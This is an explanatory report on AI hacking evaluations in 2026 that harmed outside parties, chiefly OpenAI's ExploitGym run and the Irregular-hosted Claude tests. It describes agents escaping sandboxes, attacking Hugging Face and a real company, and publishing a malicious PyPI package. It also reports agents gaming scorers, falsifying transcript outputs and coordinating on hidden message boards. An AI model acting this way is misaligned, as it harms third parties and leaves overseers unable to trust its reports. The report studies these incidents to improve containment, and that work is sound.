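# Harm to third parties from AI evaluations, and how to limit it across borders

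## What AI evaluations are and how they can harm people outside them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run evaluations, as do testing companies, which are outside firms that build or run evaluations for a developer. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can achieve at a task such as writing software or breaking into a computer. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier.

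In 2026 several evaluations, most of them tests of hacking ability, affected computers and people that had no part in them. Such an effect is a spillover, and an affected party is a person or organisation whose systems, data, accounts or time it affects. Spillovers were unlikely a few years earlier. AISI began tracking hacking ability in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. A model that only answers questions affects nobody except the person asking. Later tests gave the models computers to work with.

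### How a test runs

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps. A run is one attempt by one model at one test task. It starts with a prompt that sets out the scenario and the goal. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the model responds with the next command. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In its largest exercises that spring, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. A transcript is the full record of a run.

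This can happen with nobody watching. Anthropic (2026) assessed seven runs that had gone wrong and found that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input. Testers also repeat each task because results vary between attempts, which increases the number of runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access.

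Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In Anthropic's version, the prompt gives a fictional scenario, places the flag on another machine in the network and leaves the method open. Flags make scoring easy. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the testing company Irregular, used them as an objective measure of success even when agents had to find their own targets within a wide domain. However, this scoring doesn't measure how an agent found the flag, so one that used an unintended route gets the same score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

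A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for hacking exercises. It requires an agent to chain many steps, whereas a capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, though the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In December, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network with no planted attack path.

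The more closely a range resembles a real company's network, the harder it is for an agent to tell from appearances whether it is still inside the exercise. Anthropic noted of its own tests that a realistic-looking target is not in itself clear evidence that the target is real.

### Permission and reach

Scope means the systems that the evaluator has authorised the agent to attack or use, and the actions it may take. Human penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, work to a written scope. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms, including the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials and the conditions for stopping. AI evaluations have often defined scope more loosely. For a test in July 2026, AISI's prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but, according to OpenAI (2026),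 it gave no explicit rule for using the open internet. None of the prompts in the runs Anthropic assessed stated which systems were in scope.

Even a perfectly drafted scope only sets out what an agent is permitted to do. The sandbox and its outbound access determine what the agent can actually reach. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems, and its outbound access is the set of network connections it can make to the outside. A sandbox may have no outbound access, access only to the addresses on an approved list (an allow-list), or access to the whole internet.

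Evaluation sandboxes are often not completely isolated, because agents need software to work with. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, the company gave each run its own container, a walled-off environment with tools such as a command line and a browser, and controlled the network boundary separately. Agents that needed extra software fetched it from an internal copy of the public registries, and some workloads could also read web content through a controlled cache. Each of these services is software connected to both sides of the boundary, and an agent can probe it for flaws. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a 2026 review of such incidents, therefore treats the evaluation environment as part of the threat model.

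### Why testers remove safeguards and allow internet access

Developers usually release capable models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking-related requests or outputs. Testers often switch these filters off to measure what the model itself can do. A capability evaluation sets a lower bound, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), because completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much. A model that fails may have lacked time or a tool, or a filter may have blocked it. A tester who leaves the classifier on therefore measures the model and the filter together, and cannot tell what a criminal could do after getting around the filter. Developers want the unfiltered result because they design their safeguards around it.

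A model keeps some restraints when its classifiers are switched off. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models still had their safety training, which instils habits of refusal and caution before release. But they ran without the classifiers that would have caught a lapse in those habits. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and concluded that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Containment in such tests therefore also has to prevent harm that the classifiers would otherwise have stopped.

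AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two reasons for giving agents internet access: they need to download tools, and a capable human attacker would have the internet too. An allow-list or an internal copy of the software can usually meet the first need. Matching a real attacker's conditions requires more. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's capabilities means getting it as close as possible to the actual threat scenario. Connecting sandboxes to the internet for that purpose would depart from how technology firms have worked for a generation, which is to isolate sandboxes to prevent collateral damage.

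Lahav is right that a sealed test can understate what a model could do in the world. But fully reproducing a real attacker's conditions would include harming real victims, which no evaluator wants. The need for realism justifies lifelike test environments and perhaps some supervised access to real services, but not an open, unmonitored connection.

### Routes by which a test reaches outsiders

An agent with outbound access can affect other people in six main ways.

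- Intrusion. The agent gets into a computer, account or database that belongs to someone else, by exploiting a flaw or using a password it has found. It can then read, copy, alter or delete what is there.

- Publication of harmful files. The agent places booby-trapped code or data where others fetch it, such as a public registry of ready-made software. The harm then reaches people whom the agent never selected, including, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) notes, the operators of automated scanners.

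- Deception of real people. The agent writes to someone under an invented identity, or poses as a second person who agrees with the first, in order to get code approved or a file opened.

- Use of outsiders as relays. The agent sends its traffic through another person's account or an online service. The owner may lose no data at all and still appear to be the source of an attack.

- Mass scanning. The agent sends probes to a large number of addresses to see which of them respond and how. One probe costs its recipient almost nothing, but Anthropic counted roughly 9,000 targets in a single run, and any of them may set off an alarm that a person has to investigate.

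- Material left behind. Accounts, files, messages and exposed credentials can outlast the test that produced them. Other people may stumble on them, and so may other agents: AISI found that later agents had picked up and reused what an earlier one had left.

An agent can easily combine these routes. For example, it may scan for a weak account, use it as a relay and leave its password in public view. These routes also arise outside hacking tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that agents in an alignment evaluation probed the research organisation's website and impersonated staff in October 2026, but reached no private data.

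Affected parties may never notice, so it is hard to say how often this happens, and the known cases are best treated as a minimum. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations covered by its July disclosure, and neither had detected the activity. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about.

### Three ways a boundary fails

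In a sandbox escape, the agent breaks through isolation that was working as its builders intended, typically by exploiting a flaw they did not know about. This happened in OpenAI's internal test in July 2026, which ended in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fix is mostly engineering, with fewer services connecting the sandbox to outside systems and more layers of isolation in case one fails.

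Testers can also leave a connection open by mistake, believing they have sealed the environment, so an agent can reach outside systems without breaking through any barrier. One faulty environment at Irregular exposed outsiders to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in this way. Checking every connection before the first run would probably have prevented it. Testers who believe an environment is sealed also tend to say so in the prompt. In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the models were told they had no internet access, which makes it harder to judge what their conduct reveals about them.

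In other cases, the evaluator grants access on purpose and the agent misuses it. In AISI's test of July 2026, the sandbox around AISI's own systems held, but the agents got out through a connection that the institute had deliberately provided. Patching would not help in such a case. The evaluator has to narrow the access, state the scope more fully or watch the run closely enough to stop it.

Lawyers at the American firm Lowenstein warned that anyone who conflates these failures will choose the wrong remedy. That seems correct about prevention, although some cases fall between the categories. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in which the model fetched the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The testers had deliberately allowed access to GitHub, but for software maintenance.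 The distinction between failures matters much less once an agent is outside the test environment. A company whose database has been copied has the same clean-up to do whichever boundary failed, and live monitoring of the agent's actions could have cut the damage short in every category.

### Who bears the harm, and in which country

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone other than the one who decides on it. Spillover is a harmful externality. The evaluator and the developer decide whether to remove the classifiers and how much outbound access to allow. The affected party has no say in either decision and usually no contract with anyone involved, but it has to replace passwords, search logs and perhaps explain the incident to its customers. An evaluator that counts only its own costs will spend less on containment than the total harm would justify.

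Evaluations also have benefits for people outside them. If a test shows before release that a model can take over a company network, the developer can build safeguards and everyone else can prepare. Most of the people who benefit neither paid for the test nor know that it took place. When AISI made the case for independent evaluation in 2024, it added that state testers can use expertise that others lack to assess national security risks.

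The two externalities have opposite implications for how much testing there should be. A rule that made evaluations very expensive would deprive the public of warnings it needs, while a rule that ignored spillover would leave a few unlucky organisations to bear the harm from testing done for everyone's safety. There is less conflict over how carefully tests should be run, because better containment reduces the harm and lowers the benefit only to the extent that it makes the test less informative.

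A spillover is cross-border when the tester and the affected party are in different countries. This can easily happen because the parties to an evaluation are often spread across several countries. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Britain has no major AI developer and tests foreign models under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. In July 2026 the British and American state testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The computing host, whose machines the agent runs on, may also be in another country, as may a shared software service such as GitHub, which has users all over the world.

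An evaluation can cross a border without anyone involved intending it. An agent goes after whatever looks useful for its task, and an internet address doesn't reliably show which country's law protects the machine behind it. The same thing can happen in training, before any evaluation begins. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The evidence is scattered along with the parties. The tester holds the transcript, the host and the software service hold their own logs, and the affected party may have only a record of odd traffic from a rented server abroad, with no sign that an AI evaluation caused it.

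## OpenAI's internal test and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in a hacking test on OpenAI's own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. There are three detailed accounts of the case. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, draws on its internal logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published a month earlier, reconstructs the intrusion from the victim's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Wijk and Cotra belong to the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

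OpenAI set limits on the independent investigation. The three researchers had six days on its premises, and the company chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They wrote that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a starting date of 26 June, but almost all of their transcripts came from 7 July or later. The public therefore knows about the earlier warnings mostly from OpenAI's description of its own conduct.

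### A test whose agents shared one service

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack, then capture a flag to prove it. The agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, without the benchmark's maintainers and with its cyber classifiers switched off.

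Two models took part in the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal-only research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran here with reduced safeguards. Wijk and colleagues put the split among the agents at roughly 95% research model to 5% GPT-5.6 Sol.

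The agents' containers had no direct connection to the internet, and the agents installed software through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package service from the company JFrog. Artifactory was the outside link that failed in July. Hugging Face's summary of its findings, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes it as one of the agents' primary permitted links outward.

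The service also connected the agents to each other, even though OpenAI had isolated each container from the others. All the agents used the same copy of the service and, until early July, the same login, so any agent could find a file that another had stored there.

### Notes between agents from May

The agents' misuse of the service began in training, before the July test. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that other agents might have it, and wrote a note into the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their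 own. The shared login let them write to the service, so they didn't have to exploit anything.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no action in response.

Some of this activity already involved Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's public login token to look for the missing protein file. On 26 May agents found six such tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service that let them reach other websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found signs that agents had also taken over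 two user accounts in May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this led to a breach.

OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity of 26 May is connected to the July intrusion. The two are probably connected indirectly. OpenAI trained its research model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI's later review found that agents had occasionally learned in training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

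### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run found another flaw in the package service and gave themselves administrator rights over it. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

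Agents kept control of the service for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. Responders investigating the outage found an account the agents had created and plug-ins that let them run commands. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had started a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

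Responders identified the message board on 27 June, a week and a half before the restart, but this information did not reach the people who could have kept the test closed. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the board at the time, or see the significance of agents communicating.

In its repair, OpenAI also treated the episode as a software fault. Agents had by then found two serious flaws in the same product within about a month, so OpenAI should have expected a third. Instead, it patched around the two flaws and went back to relying on that product to keep hacking agents off the internet.

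### Back on the internet

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restart, some with budgets that let them run for days. The first agents in their data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's event log, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later.

Removing the shared login did not stop the messages either. Agents could still create folders in the package service, so they put their messages in the folder names. One message board was active by late afternoon on 8 July, and the one that most agents came to use started at about 23:00. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on it. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

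Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. This matters for containment because OpenAI had planned for many separate agents, but they worked as one large group and shared what they found.

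On 9 July the agents gained two footholds outside OpenAI: a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Those two may be the ones the agent tested first.

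### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Early on 11 July the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face. The server that processed it disclosed some of its own confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Within half an hour these credentials were on the message board, and hundreds of agents gradually left other work to join the intrusion. At about 16:00 an agent exploited a different weakness to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. From that server, the group gained administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

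Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 already established on the board when it began, more than 90% joined.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped simultaneously. The investigators identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, none of which ran beyond that morning. They suspect that an external process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. It was apparently not a response to the intrusion, which OpenAI did not connect with its test until 20 July.

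The remaining agents still did serious damage. In the first hour of 13 July, they copied private source code from inside Hugging Face's network. Later that day, an agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change under a harmless-looking description, which set off an automated job on the company's systems. The change never reached released software. Hugging Face shut the agents out the same day, and the last action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC.

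OpenAI's test kept running for six more days. On 19 July, agents powered by another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to regain administrator rights and then took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym only after this, in response to an alert. The company has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.

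### What Hugging Face lost

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one underlying machine. According to OpenAI, they also downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network, cloud accounts, databases, code storage and internal messaging system, as well as dozens of keys to third-party services.

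The two companies describe the stolen data differently. Hugging Face's summary, in Schneier on Security, lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. The agents also read operational records of search queries. OpenAI gives no total but lists individual items, such as a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account and ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. The accounts are compatible, but nobody outside the companies can match them item by item.

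Agents also passed stolen material to one another through public Hugging Face repositories. They encrypted some of it, but OpenAI also describes an agent that copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and does not mention encryption. Other people could have downloaded those rows while they were public. In its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

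The attack's size is usually measured by the number of actions the agents took. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 events, and its later timeline gave a consistent figure of about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters of related actions. The company recovered these from logs on the Modal customer's machine, which the agents used as their base, so the total includes actions outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, then 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 on the days of the intrusion itself. More than a quarter therefore came before any agent had got into the production servers. The count may also omit actions the agents took by other routes, because it covers only what Hugging Face could recover.

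Hugging Face also had to spend time and money on the clean-up. Staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which created a little work even for people whose data the agents never touched.

The safeguards on commercial AI models made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had no such filters. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines.

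### Other people whose systems the agents used

The Modal customer was running a CyberGym application that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. Agents took full control of the customer's container, sent traffic through it and later connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Wijk and colleagues found that the container also held email credentials, and that one agent proposed using them to email the owner of a restricted dataset and ask for access. The agent dropped the idea because a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, rather than because of any technical barrier.

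At Organization 1, agents used the account of one user whose credentials they had found in a public archive. From 9 to 13 July, they stored stolen credentials and attack files in that account. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents harmed Organization 1's own data or systems. But the account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so its owner could have looked like a suspect.

Other affected parties include the Hugging Face users whose exposed tokens the agents used and the owners of the private datasets. The agents also sent requests through a public web-testing service and a website that takes screenshots. The operators of these services may not have noticed anything, since the agents looked like ordinary users making strange requests.

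The list is probably incomplete. Wijk and colleagues looked for other victims on the way to Hugging Face and found no major ones, but their remit did not cover attacks on unrelated targets. The Straits Times reported that outside researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public.

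### Why the agents went looking

The agents tried to pass the test without solving its tasks. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In OpenAI's account, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks and went to get them. Hugging Face came to the same conclusion from its own evidence.

Unsolvable tasks seem to have been the main trigger. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no model has produced a correct answer in any of OpenAI's internal testing. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence, but difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Agents with harder tasks also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning in itself made an agent more likely to join the board.

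Wijk and colleagues give a higher figure for impossible tasks, citing an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, compared with 198. The two figures measure different things because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. A task with no legitimate solution could still count as solved if any agent had captured its flag in another way.

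Training had made such shortcuts more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward for it. OpenAI's review found that probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The bare test set-up probably played a part too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software of its public coding product cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its level in the test conditions.

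Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could already produce a correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. Most of their later work, including the attack, aimed to learn how this scorer worked and to fool it. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the agents' motives and the researchers had little time to check its work.

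OpenAI had not included a scorer to check how agents obtained their flags, so any agent could have submitted the flag it already had and received full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to avoid the penalty described in the prompt, which nobody was going to apply.

The two explanations have somewhat different implications for prevention. If the agents wanted only solutions, keeping solutions off public platforms would help. If they wanted to learn about the scorer, this would have done little, because they had no good evidence that Hugging Face held information about it. Some even thought that the programs they were meant to attack might be running there. On this account, a company can become a target because an agent guesses that it might have something useful, and the company could not avoid this by removing anything. Both explanations support the same remedy for testers, which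 is to remove impossible tasks or let agents report that a task is impossible without penalty.

### What the agents knew, and what they falsified

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and a few that held back from particular steps, such as deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

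OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The independent findings don't contradict this, but they make it less reassuring, because nearly every agent on the board behaved the same way once those conditions were in place.

The accounts conflict more directly over the reliability of the transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read their records, so they developed ways to make a command appear to return output that it had not returned. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, about 7% of the total. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors work from a different record, but neither report says so. The falsified passages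 that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. Even so, agents had learned to tamper with their transcripts while the test was running, and a transcript is usually the best evidence of what an agent did to an outsider.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Before the July runs, the paper that introduced ExploitGym had publicly reported that agents won flags by unintended routes. The agents in the July runs had read the paper, and it led them to believe that the scorer would check for the intended flaw. OpenAI ran the benchmark without such a check. According to its report, OpenAI examined the question of impossible tasks during its investigation of the incident.

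A careful reader of the paper would have expected agents to cheat, but not necessarily to attack another company, since an agent can win a flag by an unintended route without leaving its sandbox. The evidence for that larger danger was in OpenAI's own systems. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet through the package service and had used Hugging Face users' tokens. By 27 June, staff knew that agents in this test were leaving each other messages and using the service to reach other systems.

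The scale was harder to predict. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation, and there is no sign in the earlier record that anyone expected hundreds of agents to divide up an intrusion among themselves. But to keep the test closed on 7 July, OpenAI only had to assume that agents which had twice broken through the package service would try again. The company now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

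## One testing company's faulty environment and three AI developers

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in test environments built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in by a model under test at Irregular, and Meta did the same a day later.

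Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and it has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes the usual assignment as at least thousands of simulations of the new model and an older one for comparison, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time to read transcripts, especially when some runs last more than a day.

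### How the connection came to be open

Although the prompts described everything as a simulation, the models reached the real internet in different ways. In one test, the agent's container had a direct connection. In another, the agent found credentials inside the exercise that also gave it internet access. In a third, the machines the agent was supposed to attack had internet access, and it routed its traffic through them.

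Anthropic calls the cause a "misconfiguration" in some places and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in others. "Misconfiguration" suggests that somebody set up the environment wrongly, while "misunderstanding" suggests that Irregular may have allowed a connection that Anthropic thought was off. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which fits a misconfiguration. But it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and its lessons include documenting each test's set-up more clearly with customers, which fits a misunderstanding. Neither company has published the technical details needed to establish the cause. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

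### The company with the same name

Irregular had invented a company for one of its tests without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain. Irregular says the test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a production database, and that the instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the agent would find it. Anthropic describes the flag as the name of a person who used the fictional company's chat application.

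In four runs of this test, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the simulated company, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

In September, Anthropic published a much fuller assessment, which described worse damage than the July report, where the extracted data was mentioned but no deletion. In the run its researchers studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded the email addresses of all the service's users (433 by its count), read their data, deleted a user account and retrieved chat histories. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

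Opus 4.7 also found signs of earlier intruders. The company's user list included entries such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

### The package on PyPI

Most Python programmers install ready-made software packages from PyPI, a public registry. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 found a document instructing the fictional company's new developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, if the registry was also simulated.

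Publishing took more than 1,300 further actions. PyPI required an email address, and the first email providers the model tried required a phone number. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic thinks a human contestant would have realised long before this that the registry was real.

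The package stayed online for a little under an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for harmful code. The scanner exposed its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies doing the same kind of check. If so, that was lucky, because these companies install suspicious software in isolated environments, but the isolation didn't protect the company whose credentials leaked. A list of excluded targets couldn't have protected it either, because the company's own scanner downloaded the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

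### The target that switched itself off

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target halfway through a test because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and ended up on the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica.

The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, including the network addresses around its lost machine. It mistook the live machines it found there for targets set up for other contestants, but they belonged to outsiders. Using well-known techniques, it got into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped the attack.

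Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it reached the internet by the same path that the research model would later use, took administrator control of an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The environments had therefore been exposing outsiders to risk for about six months before anyone noticed.

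In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outsiders after its own target had disappeared or hours of work had failed to produce the flag. Impossible tasks had the same effect in OpenAI's test. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. A working way to end the task might well have prevented that intrusion and the one in January, even with the internet connection open.

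### How the models treated signs that their targets were real

In July Anthropic described a progression across the three models it then knew about. The oldest, Opus 4.7, had recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 had suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, the research model, had stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three cases but found the pattern somewhat encouraging.

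Anthropic's later experiments made this much less encouraging. The researchers cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there many times. When they replayed the research model from the moment it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the same bias affected every decision, the model could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

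By contrast, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part, because the name matched and the site was reachable. Adding a registration record for a long-established business did not change the model's behaviour. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it continued to engage with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

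Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It noticed that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked real, and it reasoned that if they were, publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificates that identified the sites and partly because the date was in 2026. It never seriously reconsidered that conclusion. The researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and these copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

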